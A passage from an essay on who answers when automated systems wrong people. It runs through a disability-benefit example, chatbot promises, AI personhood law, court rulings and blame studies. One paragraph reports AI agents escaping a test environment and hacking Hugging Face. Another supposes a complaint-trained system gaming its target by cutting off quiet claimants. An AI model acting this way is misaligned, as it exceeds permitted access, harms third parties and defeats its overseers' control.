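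People may still respond to a machine's apology. *Who's Sorry Now* reviews earlier research which found that the way a machine acknowledges an error affects how much people trust it and whether they intend to use it again. People rated the machine higher for intelligence, likability and recovery from the error when the apology took full blame and conveyed empathy than when it was badly phrased or insincere.

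The seriousness of the error may change this. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan an experiment in which a simulated warehouse robot will make either a minor or a severe error and then give either an ordinary or a humorous apology. They expect humour to help after minor errors, but to lose its advantage or even do harm after severe ones. An error that leaves someone without an income for three months is surely severe, and a humorous apology for it would be a bad idea whatever the experiment finds.

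It makes sense for a company to measure trust and willingness to use the machine again, but an apology is supposed to give its recipient something else. The woman cannot get her disability benefit from another provider, and she has no particular need to trust the program. A warm apology that made her less inclined to ask for her arrears would score well on trust but leave her worse off.

Kiener gives a better account of what she could expect, using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened, describe the care he took and assure them that he respects the rights of others. Sometimes he should apologise. They may want to hear this from him even if they already know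 all the facts.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. Someone is answerable if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. He bases the idea on John Gardner's view that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver had a duty to guard against accidents, and after an accident the next best thing includes answering for it. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, disagree because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment.

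In the benefits case, the vendor's engineers, the people who tested the program, the officials who bought it and the caseworker all contributed to the harm and plausibly had a duty to guard against it. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces too many answerable people rather than too few. Nobody could realistically make all of them answer to the woman, and it would be arbitrary to single one out. If the head of the agency takes responsibility, as Kiener recommends, others can make the head answer without singling anyone out unfairly. A responsible computer would only add one more party who owes the woman an answer.

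### Promises that nobody stands behind

Suppose the agency's chatbot tells the woman that her payment will restart on Friday, she promises her landlord the rent, and the payment doesn't arrive. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that conversations with chatbots create a special kind of responsibility gap. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as stating, promising or ordering. Someone who makes a promise owes it to a particular person to keep it, and someone who states a fact is answerable to the hearer for its truth. People can hardly describe what a chatbot does without using words like "promised" and "told me", which imply that somebody owes them something. But the chatbot seems incapable of owing anything, and the company behind it may deny that it owes them anything either.

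One solution, proposed by Philip Nickel and others, is to treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for a person or company. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He rejects it for a more advanced assistant that learns from its owner. In his example, a future version of Alexa agrees to turn on the oven at six, but the owner comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong and explain that the device is still learning. Löhr concludes that Amazon is not responsible for the broken promise, although it would be responsible for a defective product if such errors continued for months.

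This leaves Löhr with a dilemma. Either people must broaden their idea of responsibility to cover chatbots, or they must accept that chatbots do not really make statements and promises, in which case nobody has the words to describe what chatbots do. He prefers the first option.

The benefits case is closer to the chocolate case than to the oven case. The woman was trying to talk to the agency, which chose to have the chatbot reply. She did not buy the chatbot or agree to train it. The agency did not control the chatbot's exact words, but that is a poor excuse, since it could have limited the chatbot to reading out dates from the payment system. And if the chatbot's output was not a promise, the agency still sent her a misleading text about her own money, which also calls for a remedy. A broader idea of responsibility would let her say that the chatbot broke its promise, but only the agency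 could have kept that promise.

The online forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* suggests why people might expect more from a chatbot than this. Until language models existed, anything that could give reasons for its actions could also answer for them, so nobody had to check whether the two abilities went together. One commenter replied that language models cannot make amends or bear penalties, and do not persist as a coherent thing. The last point is a serious problem for promises. If the agency's chatbot saves nothing between conversations, it will have no record of Friday's promise when the woman complains on Monday. The agency could fix this by saving the conversation and assigning a staff member to act on it.

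### Getting the payment back

Reversing the decision requires the authority to restart the payment and access to the system that makes it. A computer can have both without being a moral agent. If the agency allowed it, a program could restart the monthly 900 and send the missing 2,700 within seconds of receiving proof that the earnings belonged to someone else. The woman probably wants this most, and a machine may well do it faster than a caseworker with a long queue.

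It is much harder for the program to detect that it made a mistake. If it checks the same records with the same rule, it will find the same match and repeat the mistake. A second check is useful only if it uses evidence the first did not, such as an identity number, a letter from the employer or the woman's own account. A language model could read such a letter and might find the error without being asked to look for it. But officials would have to decide what evidence is good enough and allow the model to act on it.

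Someone also has to correct the record that caused the error, or the payment may restart on Friday and stop again at the next check. The woman cannot remove another person's earnings from her file herself, and the agency may have to ask whoever supplied the records to do it. If the agency has already told another public body that she was working, an official will have to correct that too.

### Compensation

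The agency owed the woman the 2,700 all along, so paying it is part of the reversal. Compensation covers what she lost by not having that money. Suppose she paid 300 in late fees and interest on a loan. A program could add up these costs from her bank statements, but it would need money to reimburse her. Assigning the program a share of the compensation without funding it would only reduce what she received, as the 20 percent share did when it left her 540 short.

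List recognised this when he proposed making AI systems responsible. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) quotes his suggestion that assets, financial guarantees or insurance might have to support a system's responsibility, so that "the system or its legal representatives" could pay fines and compensation. Somebody else would have to provide these funds.

Compensation need not cost much. If the program wrongly stops 30 people's payments in a year and each person loses 300 on top of the arrears, the total is 9,000, or about 0.23 for each of the 40,000 payments the program checks. The agency could set this money aside or require the vendor to insure against the losses, whether or not anyone regarded the program as responsible. An official or a tribunal would still have to decide which losses count. Late fees are easy to prove, but three months of anxiety about the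 rent is not, and a program that awarded money for that anxiety would be applying a figure somebody had chosen.

### Blame and punishment

If the woman wants someone to suffer for what happened, the program is a poor candidate. Altehenger and Menges agree, although they argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems. They doubt that making guilty parties suffer is valuable in itself, and that blame could harm a machine that has no painful experiences and no desire to avoid blame. But blame has other functions, and they ask which of these would still work if the target were a machine.

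Their argument concerns AI systems that act on something like beliefs and goals, as List's companies do. The matching program has nothing like these, so suppose the agency has replaced it with a system that does.

Blame could change the system's behaviour if it learned from complaints, or if complaints prompted a supervisor to reprogram it. A machine might be a better target for blame than a person in this respect, because it need not become defensive or blame someone else. But a system trained to reduce complaints could do so by stopping only the payments of people who rarely complain, so somebody at the agency would have to check that it was making fewer mistakes.

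Blame can also start a conversation about right and wrong. Altehenger and Menges think that current systems cannot take part in one properly, since they cannot explain or justify their decisions, but that people can still talk about what a system did, just as they discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders, who cannot reply. Similarly, people who blame a self-driving car for putting its passengers' speed before pedestrians' safety can protest and show solidarity with its victims, even if the car understands none of it.

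These functions are real, and the woman may value them. If her neighbours call what the program did to her outrageous, they let her know that she did nothing wrong. But they would do this equally well by blaming the agency, which could also reply. The slaveholders are a weak comparison for the same reason. They deserved blame for their choices, and nobody else is still around to answer for those choices, whereas the people who set the program's goals are probably still at work.

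The last function is managing relationships. Altehenger and Menges compare an AI system to a butler whose employer stops trusting him with the staff rota, and to a charity whose donors give it less money after a dangerous stunt. On this view, people do something similar when they stop relying on a faulty system and order a new one. That may be true of the agency, but the woman depends on a system she did not choose and cannot replace, because the agency decides whether to keep using it.

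Altehenger and Menges claim only that these functions give people some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons can outweigh. They admit that blaming a system could let the real culprit, such as its designer or the company, off too easily. They reply that there is sometimes no such culprit, and that even when there is one, it can be important to show solidarity with the victim immediately. They also suggest that blaming a machine that doesn't deserve it would not be unfair, because blame does not harm the machine. That may be right, but it would be unfair to the woman if the agency used the blame to close her case.

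Kiener doubts that people would need much blame if they had a workable way to make one another answer. He would leave blame open until those answers showed whether anyone was at fault. This order helps the woman because she can ask the agency to explain the match without first proving that somebody was careless. If the explanation shows that an official ignored earlier complaints, the agency can discipline him, and a court may be able to impose a penalty. The program's log might contain evidence against him, but people would have to bring the case and decide it.

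### Assurance that it will not happen again

To give the woman a credible assurance, someone must know what caused the error, be able to change it, and remain in a position to keep the change in place. Software has advantages here. A caseworker who promises to check identity numbers may forget when he is tired. If engineers change the matching rule to require them, the rule applies to every file, and they can test it on last year's 40,000 payments before using it. Altehenger and Menges similarly argue that a machine that learns from blame does not suffer from weakness of will once it has learned a lesson.

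A low average error rate would not reassure her much, because her own risk is far higher as long as the program confuses her with somebody else. The next check will almost certainly produce the same false match unless someone changes the rule or the record. The agency should therefore be able to tell her what it has changed in her file, as well as what it has done to reduce overall errors.

This is harder with a learning system, because later training could undo the correction. The agency would have to keep her case and others like it as a test that each new version must pass before it is used. The system could run the test itself and report the result. But managers would have to refuse to use a version that failed, even if it saved money on other cases, and somebody outside the agency might have to check that they did.

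### Who would have to act?

In the table, "the machine" means whatever program the agency might reasonably use, including a language model, and not just the simple matching program.

| Remedy | What the machine can do | Who must do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | Record the rule and data it used; state reasons that others can test | The agency tests those reasons and explains why it relied on the machine; the vendor explains the design |
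| Acknowledgement or apology | Report the error promptly and draft the words | An official with authority over the decision admits the error and answers the woman's questions |
| Keeping a promise | Record what it told her and alert staff | The agency honours what its chatbot said or puts right the harm from relying on it |
| Reversal | Restart the payment and send the arrears, if it has permission | Officials decide what evidence is enough and correct the records |
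| Compensation | Add up documented losses and send money from a fund | The agency, vendor or insurer provides the money; an official or tribunal decides which losses count |
| Blame and punishment | Supply evidence; change its behaviour in response to complaints | Managers, regulators or courts establish fault and impose penalties on people or organisations |
| Assurance | Apply a corrected rule to every file and rerun past errors as tests | Engineers make the correction; managers keep it in place; an outside body checks |

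## Can the law make a machine liable for harm?

A legislature could make the matching program liable for the woman's 300 in late fees and interest without deciding whether the program understands anything, just as companies are liable whether or not they have minds. The program cannot be liable now because it lacks legal personhood, which would let it own property, owe debts and be sued.

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has addressed the question. When an object does harm, courts normally look for a subject to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. If they find none, they treat the harm as an act of God and the victim bears the loss. Making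 an AI system a legal person would give the victim another party to sue, but she would gain little if that party owned nothing.

### What makes a company worth suing

Alexander and colleagues describe two kinds of legal person. The law recognises human beings, who exist whether or not any law mentions them, but it creates companies. Lawyers call companies fictional persons, using "fictional" in its old sense of "made" rather than "unreal". A legislature could create a fictional person for a program too, without settling whether companies or programs can be moral agents.

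A company makes a good defendant for practical reasons. If the woman sues the vendor, she can look up its name, its address and who must accept the court papers in a public register. If nobody responds, the court can decide the case anyway. If she wins and the vendor doesn't pay, the court can have the money taken from the vendor's bank account. And if a company disobeys an order, a court may be able to punish the people who run it. In LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making certain false claims. It threatened a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, or detention, which members of Google's management would serve. Such a threat can make a company comply if its managers want to avoid detention.

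To hold a program liable, people would first need to be able to identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call this addressability in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), and suggest that an AI agent could register with a trusted authority or have a cryptographic address, a digital identifier that is very hard to forge. But a vendor can run a thousand copies of a program and replace them all overnight. The law would have to specify whether a new version inherits the old one's debts, because otherwise the vendor could cancel them by releasing an update.

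The program would also need money to compensate people. Suppose a law makes it a legal person and requires the vendor to give it 10,000, slightly more than the 9,000 that its 30 errors cost people in an ordinary year. Then a faulty update wrongly stops 400 payments, and each person loses 300 on top of the arrears. The program owes 120,000 but can pay each person only 25. If the vendor and the agency had remained liable, each person could have claimed the full 300 from them.

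A larger fund or an insurance policy would solve this problem, but a vendor that paid for either would gain little from not being liable itself. Supporters of personhood can reply that companies also have limited liability, which societies accept because it encourages investment. A cap on what a program owes might similarly encourage vendors to build useful systems. That argument is reasonable, but people like the woman would in effect subsidise those systems when something goes badly wrong.

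Finally, someone has to respond to court orders. A capable AI agent could perhaps read a claim and draft a defence, but if it ignored the judgment, the court would have no manager to detain, as it might with a company.

### Electronic persons and empty shells

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was the last in a list of options that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

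The following year, more than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that company law was a poor model, because people represent and direct a company, but nobody would do this for a robot. The Commission never proposed such a status.

A law could meet the experts' second objection by requiring every electronic person to have a human representative. But then it is hard to see what the new status would add. A vendor that wants a separate legal person to own its program and be liable for it can already set up a company, which comes with directors and accounts.

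In 2017, Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. The vendor could transfer its program to an electronic person with almost no assets, keep the fees, and refer anyone with a complaint to the program. The woman would win her case, but the electronic person would have little money to pay her.

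Some owners use ordinary companies as shells to avoid liability, and courts sometimes respond by making the owners pay. A law on electronic persons could let courts do the same. But a victim would have to prove both the harm and the owner's misuse of the electronic person, when she could otherwise have sued the owner from the start.

### Arresting a ship

Leibo and colleagues propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. They think this debate goes wrong when it treats personhood as all or nothing. Under their proposal, an AI agent might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than what the system really is.

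The best case that supporters of machine liability offer involves an agent that nobody owns. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it eventually does harm, there is no owner to sue, and the code may have come from volunteers all over the world.

Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent to a ship. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and pay the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to cover it. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

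Alexander and colleagues interpret such cases differently. In 1828 American courts heard *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but nobody thought the casks had done anything wrong. Such a suit gives a court authority over property, whoever owns it, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in that property. If Alexander and colleagues are right, a legislature could let courts seize a stray agent's funds without making the agent a legal person.

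Leibo and colleagues could reply that being open to seizure is one of the obligations in their bundle, and that they don't mind what it is called. That would leave little to disagree about in the case of the ownerless agent. The name still matters, because their bundle can also include rights. A legislature that only wanted a way to pay victims might do better to write a law about seizing funds.

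Ships make unusually good security for a debt because they are valuable, they have to enter port, and nobody can copy them. If a court seized an agent's software, another copy might be running elsewhere, and the code might be free to download. The agent's money would be more useful to its victims, but only if the money was in an account the court could freeze.

None of this helps the woman much. Maritime law had to deal with shipowners who were hard to find, but she can easily find the agency and the vendor.

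### The states that rule it out

Several American states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. At the end of June, bills were also pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, also had a case pending that challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers.

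Ohio's House Bill 469 would void any attempt to make an AI system bear liability, according to a legislative attorney's summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). It would also bar AI systems from being persons, marrying, owning property or managing a company. The user or owner would be responsible for any harm the system caused, directly or indirectly, even through misuse. The developer or manufacturer could be liable if a defect caused the harm, and labelling the system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse them. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the legislature's page, *House Bill 469* (Ohio House).

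Supporters of these laws want to keep companies from blaming their software. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor spoke of companies shifting "accidents onto the AI", and Utah's sponsor reportedly wanted to stop people from "weaponizing" personhood. Rost accepts this concern but objects that the laws are too categorical. None of them has an expiry date or a way to review new evidence, and some declare that AI systems are not conscious, a question scientists have not settled. He recommends a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

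Rost overstates how permanent the laws are, because a later legislature can repeal them. His objection to the declarations about consciousness is stronger, but lawmakers could meet it by barring AI systems from bearing liability without mentioning consciousness. Liability does not require consciousness, since companies are liable although nobody thinks they are conscious. And if an AI system did turn out to be conscious, that would be a reason to treat it well, but hardly a reason to let it take over its owner's debts.

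Even if the law bans legal personhood for AI, a vendor can still put its program in a company with no money to pay damages. A separate provision of the Ohio bill would make the parent company liable if the victim could show that somebody deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself from liability. The victim would have to prove this about a business whose records she has probably never seen.

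### The chatbot defence

Courts and legislators have mostly refused to let companies escape liability for harm from AI by blaming the machine. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts from a BBC report. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused his application because he had to request the discount before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

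In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. If he had accepted the airline's argument, Moffatt would have been left with a claim against the chatbot, which had no money to pay damages.

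The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to the benefits agency's chatbot and its promise of a payment on Friday.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislative committee's analysts knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, though they mentioned that Air Canada had tried it.

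Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system worked, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. Under the final text, a defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and may show that another person or entity was at fault.

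Suppose the agency had switched to a learning program that came to treat a common surname as evidence of a match. The agency could not argue that the program acted autonomously, but under these exceptions it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program would learn. This is roughly Andreas Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. A judge might reply, as Matthias's critics do, that the general risk was foreseeable. That dispute would decide the case, and the statute does not settle it.

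The agency and the vendor could also blame each other, but neither could easily assign a share of the fault to the program. The arrangement that left the woman 540 short would probably be impossible in California.

The statute may not cover the original program. It defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and comparing two names and two dates of birth may not count as inference. This probably makes little difference, because a vendor could not credibly claim that a rule its own engineers wrote had acted by itself.

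The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, told the committee that the bill would not make it any easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. Plaintiffs must still establish every element, including carelessness in an ordinary negligence claim.

### Agents that nobody told to do it

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US federal consumer protection agency, took a similar position on AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports his view that talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability for what they caused. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

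The comparison works well for an agent that does what its user asked, but less well when the agent does something nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a poorly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ferguson's principle suggests that OpenAI should answer for this, and the commission has reportedly opened an investigation. But the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. The agents are not people, and the people who built them may not have intended the break-in. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to the acts of agents.

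Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning applies most clearly to laws that require intent. The victim of a break-in by an agent might still sue the developer for failing to contain it carefully, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and standards in the field are new.

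This is awkward for the Trump administration, which wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Members of Congress have proposed two ways to make this true. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would not need to prove intent or carelessness, so her proposal would do far more to close Weil's gap.

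Making the agent a legal person would not close the liability gap nearly as well. Prosecutors could charge the agent and might even prove something like intent, but a conviction would not compensate the victim or give the developer much reason to build a better test environment.

### Google's own words

The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 comes closest to explaining why a company should answer for text that none of its employees wrote. In January, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI-generated overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. Google's system had made much the same mistake as the matching program by confusing the publisher with other companies. None of the pages it linked to made the connection.

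The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

German law distinguishes two ways of being answerable for an unlawful statement. Someone who makes the statement is a direct infringer. A search engine that only helps people find other people's statements is an indirect one, and has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that it belonged in the second group. The court disagreed for several reasons:

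1. The overview was in its own words, had its own structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
2. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
3. Google could check an overview against the pages it drew on, whereas it cannot check the truth of everything on the internet.
4. People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI overviews.

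Google also said that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that the chance to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. It added that an overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link.

The court also considered what would happen if it accepted Google's argument. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The judges treated this responsibility gap as a reason to hold the company directly liable.

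The judges did not have to find that Google had been careless. German law does not require fault for an order to stop an infringement, so it did not matter whether anyone at Google could have predicted the text. This is a good answer to Matthias, but only for this type of remedy. The publishers did not ask for damages, which usually do require fault under German law.

German law strongly protects opinions, and Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression. But the court gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm produced the overview and it did not express any person's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for the overview as its own statement, without the full protection a human author would have had.

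The ruling may not last, because it is an interim injunction from a regional court and Google has announced an appeal, as Techdirt reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the ruling as part of a trend, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other laws. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle the matter nationwide.

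Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what that system produces. A Berlin decision of 1 June suggests that this is too broad. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a perfume maker that objected when Google's overviews recommended cheap imitations of its scents. The court found that Google was not using the perfume maker's trademarks as its own, partly because the overviews kept close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. Although the law was different, the text was different too, and a company's liability may depend on how far its system departs from its sources.

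Security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Techdirt, thinks this kind of liability could make many AI agents unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors. He may be right, but a service's profits are a poor measure of its value if it makes money only when other people bear the cost of its mistakes.

### Losses that the rules leave out

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless. The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

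The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as the woman's 300 in late fees and interest. She might have a claim if the three months without income caused a psychological illness that a doctor could diagnose, but ordinary worry about the rent would not be enough.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove a causal link in fault-based claims under national law. These claims can cover some losses that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

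Courts in common-law countries are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. Moffatt benefited from an exception because he had relied on false information that the airline carelessly gave him. The woman lost money because the program stopped her payments, not because she relied on information from it. She would normally recover her 2,700 in arrears through an appeal, whatever these rules say about carelessness, because the agency owes it under benefits law.

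Even if a court were willing to compensate her for the 300 she lost, she would have to prove that somebody's fault caused the loss, which can be difficult when a system makes many mistakes. Suppose the agency carelessly failed to check identity numbers, and checking them would have prevented 12 of the year's 30 errors. If nobody can tell which 12, there is a 40 percent chance that carelessness caused any particular person's loss. Civil courts in common-law countries usually require a chance above 50 percent, so all 30 people would lose their cases, although the agency's carelessness cost 12 of them a total of 3,600. If the check would have prevented 18 errors, the chance would be 60 percent. All 30 could then win, and the agency would pay 9,000 although its carelessness had caused only 5,400 of the losses.

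An engineer could avoid this problem with the original matching program by running each of the 30 files again with the identity check added. To do the same with a learning program, the engineer would need the exact version that made the decision and the data it used. Zweifel-Keegan expects American companies to need logs showing who authorised an agent's task, what permissions it had and what limits applied. Those logs would help to establish who was in charge, but would not be enough to repeat the decision. Unless the agency had also kept the old version and its data, the woman might never be able to prove that the missing check made a difference to her.

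## Whom do people blame when a machine decides?

Deborah Johnson feared that blaming a program would let people escape responsibility, while Bernd Carsten Stahl hoped that it would make them stop using the program. Psychologists and economists have since tested similar predictions about how people behave, mostly by asking participants to read a story about a harmful decision and rate how much blame each party deserves.

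These experiments can show whom people blame but not who deserves it. Stuart and Kneer (2021) accept this about their own experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, but argue that a widespread habit of blaming machines would eventually matter to morality and law even if it were a mistake. This seems right, since members of the public sit on juries and elect legislators.

### The early studies

In the mid-1990s, Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students. Twenty-four of them (83 percent) thought that computers make decisions, have intentions, or both, and six (21 percent) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. This is surprising because the students presumably knew more than most people about how programs work. But the sample was too small and unusual to show how common such views were.

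In *Are Computers Scapegoats* (1998), Moon and Nass asked when users will blame a computer for a failure. People tend to take credit for their successes and blame something else for their failures, which psychologists call self-serving bias, and a computer is convenient to blame. The early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites this study as evidence that people attribute responsibility to computers, but adds that this tendency does not justify blaming them. In a later experiment, Jia, Wu and Sundar had people play a game with a smartphone app. They expected players to attribute more of a bad result to the app and more of a good one to themselves, but the results only partly supported this.

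### Bail decisions

Most experiments cover only one sense of "responsible". Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight, several of which resemble Hart's. Their participants read about real defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had applied for bail. In one experiment, with 200 people, a program or a human advised the judge. In the other, with 194, a program or a human judge made the decision. Each person read eight cases, four with a program and four with a human, and rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

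Participants rated humans higher than programs on the kinds of responsibility that come with a job, such as having the authority and skills to do it. They rated programs and humans about equally for causing the outcome, for blame and for having to compensate victims. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify what it did, and they expected this as much from a program that made the decision as from a judge.

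The finding about blame is less dramatic than it sounds, because participants were reluctant to blame either programs or humans. They gave blame and compensation the lowest ratings of all for both. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought compensation was a matter for the court or the government, but the survey did not ask about either. The demand for reasons is stronger evidence, and it fits the benefits case, where the woman first asks why her money stopped.

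### Wanting to punish a machine

A larger study found that many people want to punish machines even though they doubt it would work. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,315 Americans and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Participants read about an AI program, a robot or a person causing harm in medicine or war. The table gives the average ratings in the main survey, on a scale from 0 to 3.

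| | AI program or robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

The people who read about a machine also answered questions about punishing machines in general, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they did not think punishment would deter a machine (−0.75) or satisfy the wish for retribution (−0.89). They thought machines could learn from their wrongs (0.55), but they opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay compensation.

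Participants also disagreed about punishing machines, which the average rating of 1.42 doesn't show. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers spread around the average, was 1.28. It would have been 1.12 if participants had divided evenly among the four possible answers, so many must have chosen either 0, because they saw no point in punishing the machine, or 3, because they firmly wanted to.

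Participants who thought machines could learn from their wrongs did not want to punish them any more than others did (a correlation of −0.02), which is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that people may want to reform machines. Those who thought punishment would deter machines did want more of it (0.34). The order of the questions may also explain some of the conflict. Participants judged whether punishment would work before they read about anyone getting hurt, and the story may have made them angrier and less concerned with what punishment would achieve.

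It is also unclear what punishment would satisfy people. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) discusses machine versions of human punishments, such as deletion instead of execution or community work instead of a fine, and notes that the public might not accept these as punishments. If an agency deleted its program, people might therefore still look for someone to punish.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

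In the benefits case, the program produced a false match and the caseworker approved it. The closest experiments involve cars that a human and a machine control together. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five such studies, published as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their stories, one driver controls the car, a second can override the first, and the car kills a pedestrian. Sometimes only the second driver makes a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian when the car was on a safe course. Sometimes both make mistakes, the first by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to intervene.

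When only one driver made a mistake, people gave that driver most of the blame, whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made a mistake, people blamed the machine less. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants. The ratings combine blame and causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

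| Driver and supervisor, both mistaken | Rating of the driver | Rating of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Human, supervised by machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine, supervised by human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Human, supervised by human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Machine, supervised by machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A machine that shared control with a human got 11 to 15 points less blame than one that did the same thing alongside another machine. The researchers do not know why, but low expectations of machines probably don't explain it, because participants considered the human and machine drivers equally competent.

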